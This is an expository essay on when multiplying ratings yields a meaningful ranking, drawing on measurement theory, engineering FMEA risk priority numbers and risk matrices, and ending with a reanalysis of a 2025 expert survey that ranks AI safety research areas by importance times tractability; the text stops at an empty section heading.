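# Multiplicative priority scores for ranking AI alignment research agendas

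## When a product of scores means something

AI alignment research tries to make AI systems act as the people who build and use them intend. Its many areas include interpretability, which studies what happens inside a trained model, and evaluation methods, which test what a model can and will do. Funders cannot pay for everything, so some rate each area on a few criteria, multiply the ratings, and rank the areas by the product. The usual criteria are importance, meaning how much good would come from solving the area's problem, and tractability, meaning how much progress a given amount of extra work or money would bring. A 2025 survey of 53 experts used the product of these two ratings. Other exercises also include neglectedness, meaning how little work an area already receives.

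Multiplying scores always produces a ranking. Measurement theory, a branch of mathematical psychology, gives conditions for telling whether that ranking reflects the research areas themselves or the arbitrary choice of numbers used to code them.

In an invented example, two areas are scored from 1 to 10 for importance and tractability. Area A gets 9 for importance and 2 for tractability, and area B gets 4 for both. The products are 18 and 16, so A ranks first. That order might have been different if the form's designers had chosen other numbers that served just as well.

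### Scale types and meaningful statements

Suppes and Zinnes (1963), in *Basic Measurement Theory*, start from a puzzle about school science. Teachers warn beginners that adding a height to a weight makes no sense, and later teach them to multiply velocities by times. Suppes and Zinnes ask, "Why does multiplication make 'more sense' than addition?" and approach the question by looking at how much choice the person measuring had. A balance shows how many times heavier one sample is than another, but the size of the gram is a convention. With an ordinary thermometer both the unit and the zero are conventions, while a head count leaves no choice of either.

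An admissible recoding changes a scale's numbers but keeps all the information they carry. Scale types differ in how many such recodings they allow. The psychologist S. S. Stevens named most of these types in the 1940s.

| Scale | Admissible recodings | Example | What stays fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinal | any strictly increasing function | hardness of minerals | order |
| Interval | x → αx + β, with α > 0 | Celsius, Fahrenheit | order, ratios of differences |
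| Ratio | x → αx, with α > 0 | mass, length, money | order, ratios |
| Absolute | none but x → x | counts | the numbers themselves |

A statement is meaningful, in the technical sense, if its truth or falsity stays the same under every admissible recoding of its scales. Roberts, Roberts and Tsoukiàs (2025), in *Meaningful, Useful and Legitimate Information in the Use of Index Numbers*, give "twice as hot" as a standard example of a claim that fails this test. In Fahrenheit, 80 degrees is twice 40, but in Celsius the same two temperatures are 26.67 and 4.44, and the first is six times the second.

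A statement can be meaningful without being true or useful. In *Measurement of Pollution*, Roberts gives the example of a man who claims to weigh 1,000 times as much as the Statue of Liberty. His claim is meaningful because it is false in both pounds and kilograms. Roberts and colleagues treat meaningfulness as necessary for relying on an index number, but far from sufficient.

### Testing the product

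If A's importance and tractability ratings are x₁ and y₁, and B's are x₂ and y₂, all positive, then x₁y₁ > x₂y₂ exactly when x₁/x₂ > y₂/y₁. That is, A has the higher product when its proportional lead on importance is bigger than B's proportional lead on tractability. In the example, the leads are 2.25 and 2. Whether the comparison is meaningful depends on whether those two proportions are facts about the areas.

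Comparisons between products are meaningful when every factor is on a ratio scale. If every importance rating is multiplied by a positive constant a and every tractability rating by a positive constant b, all the products are multiplied by ab. This preserves both their order and their ratios, so a claim that one agenda's score is 12.5 per cent higher than another's remains true. The constants a and b need not be equal, because the two units can change independently. The same reasoning applies to dividing by a ratio-scale quantity, such as dollars already spent. Absolute scales allow no recoding, so the question of whether a comparison survives it does not arise.

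A plain sum can reverse its ranking when the units of one score change. Welsch's *Constructing Meaningful Sustainability Indices* illustrates this with Dutch pollution figures for 1980 and 1985. Sulphur dioxide fell from 210 to 200 kilograms per hectare, while phosphorus rose from 306 to 310 kilotons. The average of the two numbers fell from 258 to 255, implying that the environment improved. Expressing phosphorus as the amount of nitrogen that would do the same damage multiplies its figures by ten, to 3,060 and 3,100. The average then rises from 1,635 to 1,650, implying that the environment got worse. The geometric mean of two numbers is the square root of their product, so it ranks exactly as the product does. It falls in both cases, from 253.5 to 249.0 in the first units and from 801.6 to 787.4 in the second.

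Dividing all the figures by a reference value first doesn't solve this problem, because the ranking can then depend on the choice of reference, as it did on the choice of unit. Roberts repeats Fleming and Wallace's example of three computer systems tested on five benchmarks. When each system's scores are taken relative to system R, system Z has the highest arithmetic mean, at 1.07, against 1.01 for M and 1.00 for R. When they are taken relative to system M, R has the highest, at 1.32, against 1.08 for Z. Geometric means rank R first with either reference.

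Ratings from 1 to 10 have no obvious zero, which weakens the case for the product. A 1 for tractability presumably does not mean a tenth of the progress that a 10 would bring, and few people filling in such a form could say what a 0 would mean. If the form had run from 0 to 9 with the same verbal labels, every rating would be one point lower. A would then score 8 × 1 = 8 and B would score 3 × 3 = 9, putting B first. Lowering all four ratings by anything over two thirds of a point is enough to change the order.

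The ranking can flip even when the scores are not close. Whenever each of two areas leads on one criterion, adding a large enough constant c to the importance ratings alone will put the area that leads on tractability ahead. In the example, A's lead on importance becomes (9 + c)/(4 + c), which shrinks towards 1 as c grows, while B's lead on tractability stays at 2, so B wins for any c above 1. If B had started ahead, adding a large enough constant to the tractability ratings would have put A ahead. Neither shift would change a ranking by sums, because each adds the same amount to both areas' totals. A ranking by products can change when a criterion's zero point moves, but not when its unit changes. The opposite is true of unweighted sums.

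Scales that include negative scores are even worse, because multiplying two negative scores gives a positive product. On a scale from −2 to +2, an area that scores −2 on both criteria gets a product of 4, while an area that scores −1 on both gets only 1, even though the second area is better on both criteria.

### Ordinal ratings and dominance

If the ratings give only an order, a product reliably ranks one area above another only when the first dominates the second, meaning it is at least as good on every criterion and better on at least one. Its product is then higher whichever positive numbers we assign to the ratings, as long as they preserve the order. In every other case where the products differ, some other order-preserving choice of positive numbers reverses the ranking.

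For the proof, let A lead on importance (x₁ > x₂) and B on tractability (y₂ > y₁), and suppose A has the higher product. Replace y₂ with a number M greater than x₁y₁/x₂, raise any tractability codes above y₂ so that they stay above M in the same order, and leave all other codes unchanged. Since x₁y₁ was greater than x₂y₂, M is greater than y₂, so the codes are still positive and in their original order. But x₂M is now greater than x₁y₁, so B has the higher product. If B had the higher product originally, the same argument works with A and B exchanged and importance and tractability exchanged.

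For B to outrank A in the invented areas, M has to exceed 4.5. For example, coding the fourth level of tractability as 5, and raising the code of each higher level by one, gives B a score of 20 and A a score of 18.

Dominance leaves many pairs of agendas unranked. Two five-point scales allow 25 rating profiles and 300 pairs of different profiles. In 100 of those pairs, each profile scores higher on one criterion, so neither dominates. Adding a third five-point criterion raises the undecided share from a third to 58 per cent (4,500 of 7,750 pairs). Real ratings may not be spread evenly over the grid, so the share in an actual exercise may be higher or lower.

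Many forms use the same labels for every criterion, say from "low" to "very high", and one could require each label to have the same code wherever it occurs. Some comparisons then no longer depend on the choice of codes. For example, an area with high importance and low tractability always beats one with low importance and medium tractability, because the two "lows" cancel and high is above medium. But the ranking still depends on the codes when one area has both the best and the worst of the four ratings, as A does with its 9 and its 2. Raising the top code enough makes that area win, and moving the bottom code close enough to zero makes it lose.

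When a panel rates each area, its members' ratings have to be averaged before the criteria are multiplied. Roberts uses loudness judgments on a five-point scale to show that the order of averages can depend on the numbers assigned to the levels. One group of machines gets 5, 3 and 1, which average 3, and another gets 4, 4 and 2, which average 3.33. If the five levels are recoded, from the top, as 100, 75, 65, 40 and 30, their order stays the same, but the averages become 65 and 63.33, so the first group is now louder. Multiplying the ratings instead of averaging them would not help. The products of the original ratings are 15 and 32, and they keep their order under that recoding but reverse if the top level is 1,000 instead of 100. If one group has a higher median than another, it has the higher median under every order-preserving recoding, but this only works for one criterion at a time.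 Multiplying an area's median importance by its median tractability brings back the problem described in the last few paragraphs.

### Why a product, and which product

The result for ratio scales has a converse, and it is the best argument there is for multiplying. Suppose a rule F turns n positive ratings into one positive score, that F is continuous, and that changing the units of the ratings does no more than change the unit of the score:

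F(α₁a₁, …, αₙaₙ) = K(α₁, …, αₙ) · F(a₁, …, aₙ)

for all positive α and a. The mathematical psychologist Duncan Luce proved in 1964, as Roberts recounts, that F then has to be a weighted product,

F(a₁, …, aₙ) = λ · a₁^c₁ · a₂^c₂ · … · aₙ^cₙ.

The proof starts by setting every a to 1, which gives K(α₁, …, αₙ) = F(α₁, …, αₙ)/F(1, …, 1). If G is F divided by the constant F(1, …, 1), the condition becomes G(α₁a₁, …, αₙaₙ) = G(α₁, …, αₙ) · G(a₁, …, aₙ). Taking logarithms of the ratings and of G turns the multiplications into additions. The only continuous functions that preserve addition are linear, so log G = c₁ log a₁ + … + cₙ log aₙ, which is the weighted product written in logarithms.

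Luce's condition requires the score itself to have a ratio scale, but a priority list needs only an order. Ebert and Welsch (2004) assumed only an order in *Meaningful environmental indices*. By Welsch's account of the result, a weighted product, which economists call a Cobb-Douglas function, represents the ordering if the variables are positive and measured on ratio scales with independent units, and the ordering is continuous and responds to every variable in the right direction. Any other formula with those properties will rank some pair of cases differently under some choice of units.

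For interval scales with independent zeros and units, the same analysis leaves only what social choice theorists call a dictatorial ordering, in which the ranking follows one variable wherever the options differ on it. Take any pair of areas where the first leads on importance and the second on tractability. Because two points fix a straight line, a suitable linear recoding of each criterion can turn their ratings into those of any other pair with the same pattern of leads. If recoding must not change the ranking, all such pairs must be ranked the same way, so either the area that leads on importance always ranks higher or the area that leads on tractability always does. Welsch adds that mixing scale types does not help, and water-quality indices that combine temperature (an interval scale) with pollutant loads (a ratio scale) have the same problem. So would a funder who measured importance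 in lives saved and tractability by a rating without a true zero.

Neither theorem fixes the exponents. Squaring importance, or taking the square root of tractability, gives a ranking that is equally unaffected by changes of unit. The simple product assumes that the exponents are equal, which needs a separate justification. Aczél and Roberts showed in 1989 that equality follows from adding two conditions to Luce's: an area with the same rating on every criterion gets that rating as its score, and swapping an area's ratings between criteria doesn't change its score. The first condition mostly sets the scale, by making λ equal 1 and the exponents sum to 1. The second is a claim about research, namely that a given percentage gain in importance is worth exactly as much as the same percentage gain in tractability.

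The choice of exponents can decide a ranking. If we treat the ratings of A and B as ratio-scale numbers, squaring tractability gives A a score of 9 × 4 = 36 and B a score of 4 × 16 = 64. The order changes once the exponent on tractability exceeds about 1.17 times the exponent on importance, so someone who thinks tractability deserves a fifth more weight than importance should fund B.

Formulas in physics do not generally give every quantity the same exponent. The volume of a sphere is proportional to the cube of its radius, and gravitational attraction falls with the square of the distance. Where a plain product does hold, there is a reason for it. Distance equals speed times time because speed is defined as distance divided by time. Definitions of importance and tractability could justify multiplying them in the same way if their units cancelled correctly, but simply asking raters to score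 each one on a form does not.

A weighted product also commits its user to a view about substitution, and invariance does not show whether that view is right. In an equal-exponent product, doubling one factor makes up for halving the other, whatever the area's starting scores. In a sum, a fixed gain on one criterion makes up for a fixed loss on the other. Welsch notes that a policy maker may disagree with the product's assumption, particularly if they think the variables substitute for each other less easily than it implies. Welsch considers the sum worse in this respect.

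### Scales built from trade-offs

The theorems take the scales as given. In 1964 Luce and the statistician John Tukey published the theory of conjoint measurement, which addresses how to construct such scales when no instrument can measure a quantity directly. The theory starts from judgments about combinations. *The Rasch Model as Additive Conjoint Measurement* describes the problem as deciding whether, given only the order of the combined effects of two factors, some increasing transformation of that order can be written as a sum of one part per factor.

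For research areas, the input would be a funder's preferences between whole profiles, such as "high importance, low tractability" against "medium on both". If the funder prefers high importance to medium importance at one level of tractability, they must do so at every level. Another condition links three comparisons, where (a, p) is a profile with importance a and tractability p. If (a, q) is at least as good as (b, p), and (b, r) is at least as good as (c, q), then (a, r) must be at least as good as (c, p). Any sum of two parts satisfies this condition, which follows from adding the two inequalities and cancelling the shared terms. Given these conditions and some technical ones, there are functions f and g such that the funder prefers whichever profile has the larger f(importance) + g(tractability). These functions are unique up to a change of zero for each and a shared change of unit.

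Since e^(f + g) = e^f · e^g, the same preferences can also be represented by a product. Suppose a funder sees no difference between (high, low), (medium, medium) and (low, high), and none between (medium, low) and (low, medium). Coding low, medium and high as 0, 1 and 2 and adding reproduces these judgments. So does coding them as 1, 2 and 4 and multiplying, which gives the first three profiles a score of 4 and the other two a score of 2. Coding them as 1, 2 and 3 and multiplying does not, because it gives (medium, medium) a 4 and (high, low) a 3, although the funder sees no difference between them.

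People who add ratings and people who multiply them therefore disagree mostly about which numbers to assign to the ratings. Anyone with consistent trade-offs can do either, with the right numbers for each. The exception is when a true zero on one criterion makes an area worthless whatever its other ratings, as zero tractability arguably does. A product can represent this, but a sum of finite numbers cannot. In that case the funder's judgments break the first condition, because high importance no longer beats medium when tractability is zero.

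Conjoint measurement requires more of people than most scoring exercises do, because they have to judge trade-offs, such as how much tractability they would give up for more importance. People who rate importance and tractability separately never make that judgment, and it can't be calculated from their ratings.

### The dispute over Stevens's rules

After classifying scales, Stevens listed the statistics each type permits: medians for ordinal data, means for interval data and above, and geometric means for ratio data. Many statisticians thought this was wrong, and their objections also bear on product scores.

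The best known is Lord (1953), *On the Statistical Treatment of Football Numbers*, a two-page humorous story in which a retired professor sells cloth numbers for players' shirts from a vending machine. The freshmen complain that theirs are too low. A statistician finds that the hundred quadrillion numbers in the machine have a mean of 54.3 and a standard deviation of 16.0, while the freshmen's 1,600 numbers average 50.3. The gap is ten standard errors, which has a probability below one in a hundred in a random draw, even without assuming a normal distribution. The professor objects that shirt numbers are only labels, so adding or squaring them is not allowed. The statistician replies that the arithmetic works the same way whatever the numbers represent. The professor then keeps drawing random samples and almost never sees one as extreme as the freshmen's, as the test predicts.

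Zand Scholten and Borsboom (2009), in *A reanalysis of Lord's statistical treatment of football numbers*, accept the calculation. It was used to conclude that someone had tampered with the machine, not to compare the players, for whom the numbers are labels. They argue that the machine's bias, which shows in the average of the numbers it gives out, lies on an interval scale, so the story fits Stevens's rule. That reading seems right, and the rule applies to priority lists in the same way. Anyone may multiply a 9 by a 2 and truthfully report that A has the higher product on this form. But "A should get money before B" is a claim about research, and if it changes when someone relabels the form, it depends on the labels rather than on the research.

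In *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading*, Velleman and Wilkinson (1993) make the more practical objection that banning statistics by scale type "does not work". The banned methods have often given useful results, as Stevens himself conceded in 1951. They also quote Tukey, who called the strict view dangerous some years before his paper with Luce. Tukey objected that it would treat data falling slightly short of an interval scale as merely ordinal, when all knowledge rests on approximation somewhere.

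People who fill in a scale from 1 to 10 probably do try to space the steps evenly, at least roughly, and treating their answers as only an order discards that information. Roberts also allows that if equal spacing is part of the scale, the scale is not ordinal and the loudness example does not apply. But equal spacing only makes it an interval scale, which justifies averaging the raters' scores but not multiplying scores. The zero still depends on whether the form began at 0 or at 1, and changing that was enough to put B ahead of A.

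One defence of product scores does not depend on scale types. *Statistics and the Theory of Measurement* (Hand, 1996) traces much of the dispute to two different aims. Representational measurement is meant to mirror relations among the things measured, so the choice of codes must not matter. Operational measurement is meant to predict, and a formula can predict well without mirroring anything. A funder could defend product scores as operational, arguing that areas with high products turn out to be good places to put money, whatever the 9 and the 2 stand for. To show this, the funder would need a record of past scores, a measure of how the research turned out, and a comparison with rival formulas, including the same product with the zero point moved.

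## What engineers learned from the risk priority number

Engineers have multiplied ratings for decades in failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), and they have gathered some of the evidence needed to judge whether multiplicative scores work in practice. In FMEA, a team lists the ways a product or process could go wrong, called failure modes, with the causes and effects of each. *Rethinking Failure Mode and Effects Analysis* (Flaig, 2015) traces the method to a 1949 US military procedure. Ford brought it to the car industry in the 1970s, and hospitals adopted it in the 1990s.

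The list can run to hundreds of entries, so the team has to decide where to start. Traditionally, it rates each failure from 1 to 10 for severity, likelihood of occurrence and difficulty of detection, with 10 the worst. It multiplies the three ratings to get the risk priority number (RPN), then works down from the failure with the largest RPN. A failure rated 9-2-3 has severity 9, occurrence 2 and detection 3.

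### Gaps, ties and jumps

RPNs run from 1 to 1,000, but only 120 of those values can occur. We can check this by grouping the products by how many of the three ratings are 5 or 10. Products with no such rating take 64 different values, those with one take 36, those with two take 16, and those with three take 4 (125, 250, 500 and 1,000). These counts add up to 120, and no value is counted twice because each rating of 5 or 10 adds exactly one factor of 5 to the product.

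The 1,000 possible combinations of ratings produce only 120 distinct values, so very different failures tie. For example, 9-2-3 and 3-6-3 both give 54. On the scales printed in *A new approach for evaluation of risk priorities of failure modes* (Franceschini and Galetto, 2001), the first is a rare failure that may be hazardous, and the second is a fairly common one that slightly annoys the customer. In *Problems With Risk Priority Numbers*, Wheeler (2011) picks out the 15 combinations that give 360. One is a hazardous failure that occurs without warning in about one vehicle in three, though the designers have a fair chance of catching it. Another is an equally common flaw in fit and finish that they cannot catch.

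In *An Assessment of RPN Prioritization* (2005), Bowles calls the method "seriously flawed" and adds that small changes in the ratings have uneven effects on the score. Shebl, Franklin and Barber (2012) illustrate this in *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs* with two failures that both score 192, one rated 3-8-8 and the other 8-3-8, where the first number is severity. Raising severity by one point increases the first failure's score to 256 but the second's to only 216.

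By themselves, the gaps, ties and uneven jumps are weaker evidence against multiplying than critics suggest. The floor areas of rooms with whole-metre sides also have gaps, and a 2-by-6 room really does have the same area as a 3-by-4 room. The uneven jumps would also be correct if the ratings were amounts, since going from 3 to 4 is a bigger proportional rise than going from 8 to 9. Adding the ratings removes the gaps and evens out the jumps, but makes ties more common. *A Critical Comparison of Alternative Risk Priority Numbers* (Ciani, Guidi and Patrizi, 2019) counts 28 possible sums, one of which is shared by 75 combinations of ratings. No product is shared by more than 24.

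The ties are wrong because the ratings give only an order. Wheeler calls the product of three such ratings "nonsense squared". On one of the hospital scales that Shebl and colleagues describe, an occurrence rating of 5 meant once every six months and a 9 meant once every three or four days. A failure rated 9 therefore happens about fifty times as often as one rated 5, but moving from 5 to 9 multiplies the RPN by only 1.8. If two failures are equally hard to detect, one with severity 9 and occurrence 5 ties with one with severity 5 and occurrence 9. The tie is right only if the first failure does about fifty times as much harm each time it happens, and the raters never judged whether it does.

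If each step on a scale multiplies the frequency or harm by about the same factor, the ratings are in effect logarithms and should be added. Ciani and colleagues report that the 2018 edition of the international FMEA standard, IEC 60812, includes a sum of the three ratings for such cases. The sum is still valid only if a step stands for the same multiple on every scale.

### Whether teams reach the same numbers

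Even as a purely practical guide, the RPN ought to give different teams similar answers. Shebl, Franklin and Barber (2009), in *Is failure mode and effect analysis reliable?*, tested this in a British hospital setting by having two teams separately analyse the use of the antibiotics vancomycin and gentamicin. According to Westgard's (2012) summary in *Is Risk Analysis Reliable?*, each team listed about 50 failure modes, but only 17 were on both lists. The RPNs added up to 1,165 for one team and 4,518 for the other, and the teams did not agree on the five most urgent failures.

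Multiplication doesn't explain all of the disagreement, because teams with different lists would disagree under any formula, but it magnifies differences in how harshly people score. If two teams had identical lists and one rated all three factors 57 per cent higher, its totals would be about 3.9 times as high, although the order of the failures would be the same.

Shebl and colleagues (2012) compared the teams' work with three years of incident reports. Of 22 relevant incidents, nine were of types the teams had not listed, and seven of these were omitted doses. The teams' severity and probability ratings had no significant correlation with those in the reports. Incident reports are an imperfect standard for comparison because staff don't report every incident. The reports also record the harm that happened, while FMEA teams tend to imagine the worst harm that could happen.

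Even within one team, the ranking can depend on how members combine their scores. Ashley and Armitage (2010), in *Failure Mode and Effects Analysis*, had a team score 30 possible errors in giving chemotherapy, both by averaging independent ratings and by discussing each error until they agreed. Almost three fifths of the errors got different scores under the two procedures, and discussion put nearly twice as many above the cutoff for action. Detection may be the hardest factor to agree on, though the RPN gives it the same weight as severity and occurrence. In *Application of an updated severity‐based FMEA approach to Radiation Therapy QA*, radiotherapy specialists from several institutions found consensus harder to reach on detection than on the other two factors, even after discussion.

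### The table that replaced the product

Car-parts suppliers that sold to both North American and European manufacturers had a more practical complaint, which was that they had to follow two handbooks with different rating tables (VDA QMC, *Failure Mode and Effects Analysis*, 2023). The Automotive Industry Action Group (AIAG) published one in North America, and the German car industry association (VDA) published the other. In 2019 the two bodies published a joint handbook that dropped the RPN.

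Gray (2019), an AIAG director, gives the reasons in a set of slides titled *AIAG & VDA FMEA Handbook*. The RPN weights the three factors equally, and it cannot distinguish between combinations that share a value, such as the 21 that produce 80, from 10-8-1 to 1-8-10. Users of the RPN had already addressed the worst of this with an exception. According to Quality Digest's *AIAG/VDA's FMEA Manual* (2020), a severity of 9 or 10 required attention whatever the RPN.

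The replacement is a table that assigns each combination of ratings a high (H), medium (M) or low (L) action priority. High means the team must improve its controls or record why the existing ones are good enough. Medium means it should do so, and low means it may. The version below follows *FMEA Risk Analysis on the Basis of Action Priorities* (Panyukov, Kozlovskii and colleagues, 2022). The four letters in each cell are for detection ratings of 7–10, 5–6, 2–4 and 1, in that order. The priority is always low when severity is 1.

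| Occurrence | Severity 9–10 | Severity 7–8 | Severity 4–6 | Severity 2–3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8–10 | H H H H | H H H H | H H M M | M M L L |
| 6–7 | H H H H | H H H M | M M M L | L L L L |
| 4–5 | H H H M | H M M M | M L L L | L L L L |
| 2–3 | H M L L | M M L L | L L L L | L L L L |
| 1 | L L L L | L L L L | L L L L | L L L L |

The table needs only the order of the ratings, and a failure that is worse on every factor never gets a lower priority. But its priorities depend on someone's decision about how much severity outweighs occurrence. A failure rated 9 for severity, 6 for occurrence and 1 for detection is high priority with an RPN of 54, while one rated 6, 7 and 10 is medium priority with an RPN of 420. Panyukov and colleagues question the high priority, because a detection rating of 1 mostly applies when the design has already ruled the failure out. They also estimate that severity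 counts about four times as much as detection, and occurrence twice as much. These estimates depend on coding high, medium and low as 9, 3 and 1, which is also an arbitrary choice.

Raising occurrence by one point, from 9-1-7 to 9-2-7, moves a failure from low priority to high, skipping medium. The table also gives 9-2-3 and 3-6-3 the same low priority. Of the 200 combinations with severity 9 or 10, 36 are low, so those cases require less under the new table than they did under the old exception. The table rates 318 of the 1,000 combinations high and does not rank them, so a 4-8-5 failure has the same priority as a 10-10-10.

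Wheeler would sort failures by severity, breaking ties by occurrence and then by detection. This avoids arithmetic, but a one-point difference in severity then outweighs any difference in occurrence or detection. One reader of his column asked whether an 8-1-1 failure is really a bigger risk than a 7-9-9. Franceschini and Galetto also use only the order of the ratings. When all three factors are equally important, their rule scores each failure by its lowest rating, which puts 10-10-1 below 2-2-2. They have to assume that a given level means the same degree of danger on every scale.

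### Coarse ratings and negative correlation

Replacing ratings with real quantities would answer the objection about ordinal scales, but grouping those quantities into broad categories can bring errors back. Cox showed this in 2008 for risk matrices, the grids that assign a priority to each pairing of a likelihood category with a severity category. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) repeats Cox's example of two fuel leaks. One leak spills an ounce five times an hour, and the other spills ten pounds once a week. Under a US military standard, both arguably get the top frequency rating, so the larger spill is rated high risk and the smaller medium. But the smaller spills add up to 840 ounces a week, or 52.5 pounds, more than five times as much fuel as the larger spill.

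The errors can be systematic when more severe hazards are rarer. Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu (2015), in *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?*, explain Cox's construction. Let severity s and frequency f each run from 0 to 1, call each low below 0.5 and high above it, and let risk be s × f. The matrix rates a hazard as high risk if both are high, low risk if both are low, and medium risk otherwise. Suppose every hazard on the list satisfies f = 0.75 − s. The matrix then gives a medium rating to a hazard with s = 0.1 and f = 0.65, whose risk is 0.065, and a low rating to one with s and f both at 0.375, whose risk is 0.141.

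The matrix misorders every such pair on the line. The risk s(0.75 − s) is largest in the middle, where both ratings are low, and falls towards the ends, where one of them is high. So every hazard rated medium has a smaller risk than every hazard rated low. Random guessing would order half of these pairs correctly on average. Multiplying the ratings, with low coded as 1 and high as 2, gives the same wrong order.

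Whether negative correlation causes this depends on where the hazards fall relative to the category boundaries, which users often won't know. If the hazards satisfy f = 1.2 − s instead, the ones in the middle are high on both ratings and have the largest risks, so the matrix correctly puts them first.

Vatanpour and colleagues expect negative correlations to be common, because organisations work hardest at making serious hazards rare. Flaig gives an example from manufacturing, where a deep scratch is easier to detect than a faint one. Research areas may follow the same pattern if the most important problems tend to be the least tractable.

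Vatanpour and colleagues tested how much this matters in practice by placing 12 infections that blood transfusions can transmit on a matrix with logarithmic categories. Frequency and severity had a correlation of −0.81, but the matrix still put the larger risks in the higher category. However, it also put risks that differed by a factor of 1,000 in the same category. The matrix ranked a smaller risk above a larger one only after the researchers added invented hazards that fitted the trend in the data. It rated two of these, with risks of 0.21 and 0.5, as medium, while it rated a real virus with an estimated risk of 10 as low. The researchers concluded that matrices should inform decisions but not determine them.

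### What the rough product is good for

Defenders of the RPN can fairly say that it separates the extremes. All 93 combinations with an RPN above 420 are high priority in the new table, and all 159 with an RPN below 28 are low. That agreement doesn't prove either method right, but the new table was meant to correct the product and still matches it at the extremes. The two methods disagree in between, and RPNs from 54 to 210 include failures of all three priorities. But Cox did not accept rough screening as a general defence. In a passage quoted by Wolters Kluwer, he argued that matrices can be very useful when likelihood and consequence rise together, but that assuming they at least pick out the serious problems "is not necessarily justified".

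The exercise also makes a team consider each factor and explain its disagreements. Ashley and Armitage favour scoring by consensus partly for this reason, and Shebl and colleagues found FMEA useful for mapping how care is delivered, despite their doubts about its scores. But the discussion takes a lot of time. In an editorial quoted by Westgard, the same researchers put a typical hospital FMEA at eight people in eight meetings of an hour and a half, or 96 staff hours. Teams can also have this discussion without multiplying the ratings. Wheeler, who calls using RPNs "an exercise in absurdity", would keep the three ratings at the design stage, when there are no data yet.

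Many teams still multiply the ratings, often applying a cutoff to the product. In *A technology‐specific risk analysis of surface guided radiation therapy*, a radiotherapy team discussed its scoring differences until it agreed, then selected the failures with an RPN of 100 or more for further work. That rule selects a failure rated 3-6-6, with an RPN of 108, but not one rated 10-3-3, with an RPN of 90. Barsalou (2022), in *Investigation into a Potential Reduction of FMEA Efforts Using Action Priority*, compared the same cutoff with the new table on 10,000 simulated sets of ratings. About 13 per cent of the failures in the table's low-priority category had an RPN of at least 100, and about 8 per cent of those in its high-priority category had a lower one.

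## A 2025 survey that multiplied importance by tractability

A recent ranking of AI research multiplies ratings as the RPN does, but uses two instead of three. In *Expert Survey*, O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025) divided technical work on AI reliability and security into 105 research areas and asked experts how important and how tractable each one was. They wanted to show funders and policymakers which areas offer the most risk reduction for the money.

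The team invited 515 researchers, mainly authors of papers it had chosen as examples of the areas, and 53 replied between December 2024 and March 2025. Each chose one or more of 20 broad categories that matched their expertise and rated the areas in them, skipping any they did not know well. This produced 546 assessments, about five per area. The team dropped 29 areas that had two or fewer ratings on either question, including every area under fairness, accountability, ethics and privacy. An area may therefore be missing from the final list of 76 because too few people rated it, not because its ratings were low.

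Both questions asked for agreement with a statement. The importance statement was that solving an area's core challenges and applying the solutions "would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm" from AI, where severe harm means more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in economic damage. The tractability statement was that about $10 million of extra investment over two years would bring "significant, measurable advancements". The five possible answers ran from "strongly disagree", coded as 1, to "strongly agree", coded as 5. The team averaged the ratings on each question and multiplied the two averages to get what it called a promise score, with a maximum of 25. These areas came top:

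| Area | Mean importance (ratings) | Mean tractability (ratings) | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergence and task-specific scaling patterns | 5.00 (3) | 4.25 (4) | 21.25 |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) evaluations | 4.67 (3) | 4.33 (3) | 20.22 |
| Evaluating deception and related abilities | 4.75 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 20.19 |
| Oversight and monitoring of AI agents | 4.67 (9) | 4.22 (9) | 19.70 |
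| Cyber evaluations | 4.50 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 19.13 |

The first of these is research on forecasting which new abilities will appear as models get larger.

The team multiplied the two scores because, in its words, areas "must excel in both dimensions to warrant prioritization". A product rewards balance. An area with 3 on both criteria scores 9, while one with a 5 and a 1 scores 5, although both pairs add up to 6. But how heavily a product penalises imbalance depends on where the scale starts, and the team's reason for multiplying doesn't determine that.

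### Renumbering the answers

If we code the five answers from 0 to 4 instead of 1 to 5, every mean falls by one point, which can change the ranking. On the published list, research on the mechanisms and limits of reasoning in large language models has means of 5.00 and 3.50, for a score of 17.5. Evaluation methodology and metrics has means of 4.14 and 4.20, for a score of 17.4. With the new coding, the scores become 4.00 × 2.50 = 10.00 and 3.14 × 3.20 = 10.06, so evaluation methodology moves ahead. Lowering all the ratings by more than 0.64 points is enough to reverse their order.

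The full results contain other reversals. Access control, which includes restricting who can reach a model, falls from 44th to 48th, dropping behind verifiable AI architectures, lifelong learning in agents, iterated distillation and amplification (a proposal for training strong systems with the help of weaker ones), and tamper-proofing. Debate, in which models argue and a human judges, leads continuous security monitoring 14.35 to 14.33 on the published scale but trails it 7.75 to 7.76 on the new one. Work on preventing models from copying themselves out of their developers' control drops behind embedded agency, the theoretical study of agents that are part of the world they reason about.

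Another natural choice is to code "neutral" as 0, so that the answers run from −2 to +2. Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues (2023), in *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance*, coded a nearly identical agreement scale this way, and O'Brien and colleagues name that survey as a methodological inspiration. Schuett and colleagues had only one rating per item and did not multiply anything, so negative numbers caused them no trouble. In a product they do:

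| Area | Means | Product, 1 to 5 | Product, 0 to 4 | Product, −2 to +2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergence and scaling | 5.00, 4.25 | 21.25 (1st) | 13.00 (1st) | 2.50 (1st) |
| Mechanisms of reasoning | 5.00, 3.50 | 17.50 (joint 12th) | 10.00 (14th) | 1.00 (joint 18th) |
| Evaluation methodology | 4.14, 4.20 | 17.40 (14th) | 10.06 (13th) | 1.37 (12th) |
| Access control | 4.75, 2.75 | 13.06 (44th) | 6.56 (48th) | −0.44 (75th) |
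| Optimisation and loss landscapes | 2.00, 2.33 | 4.67 (76th) | 1.33 (76th) | 0.67 (30th) |

The area ranked last on the published list rises to 30th. Its raters leaned towards disagreement on both questions, so both of its means are negative and their product is positive. Access control falls to second from last, although only two areas scored higher on importance.

Nobody would use the centred list to decide which research to fund. It wrongly puts zero at "neutral", which doesn't mean "worth nothing". The published scale is open to the same objection, because its zero is one step below "strongly disagree" and nobody has shown that this point means "worth nothing".

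Changing the coding from 1–5 to 0–4 reverses only 12 of the 2,850 pairs of areas, and the top ten stay in the same order on all three codings. One reason is that importance and tractability are positively correlated in these data. A shift that keeps the ratings positive can reverse a pair only if one area leads on importance and the other on tractability, which is true of only about 800 pairs (28 per cent). By contrast, the correlation that caused problems for risk matrices was negative. The positive correlation here could mean that important problems in this field also tend to be tractable, or that respondents who like an area rate it high on both questions.

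### Dominance on the published means

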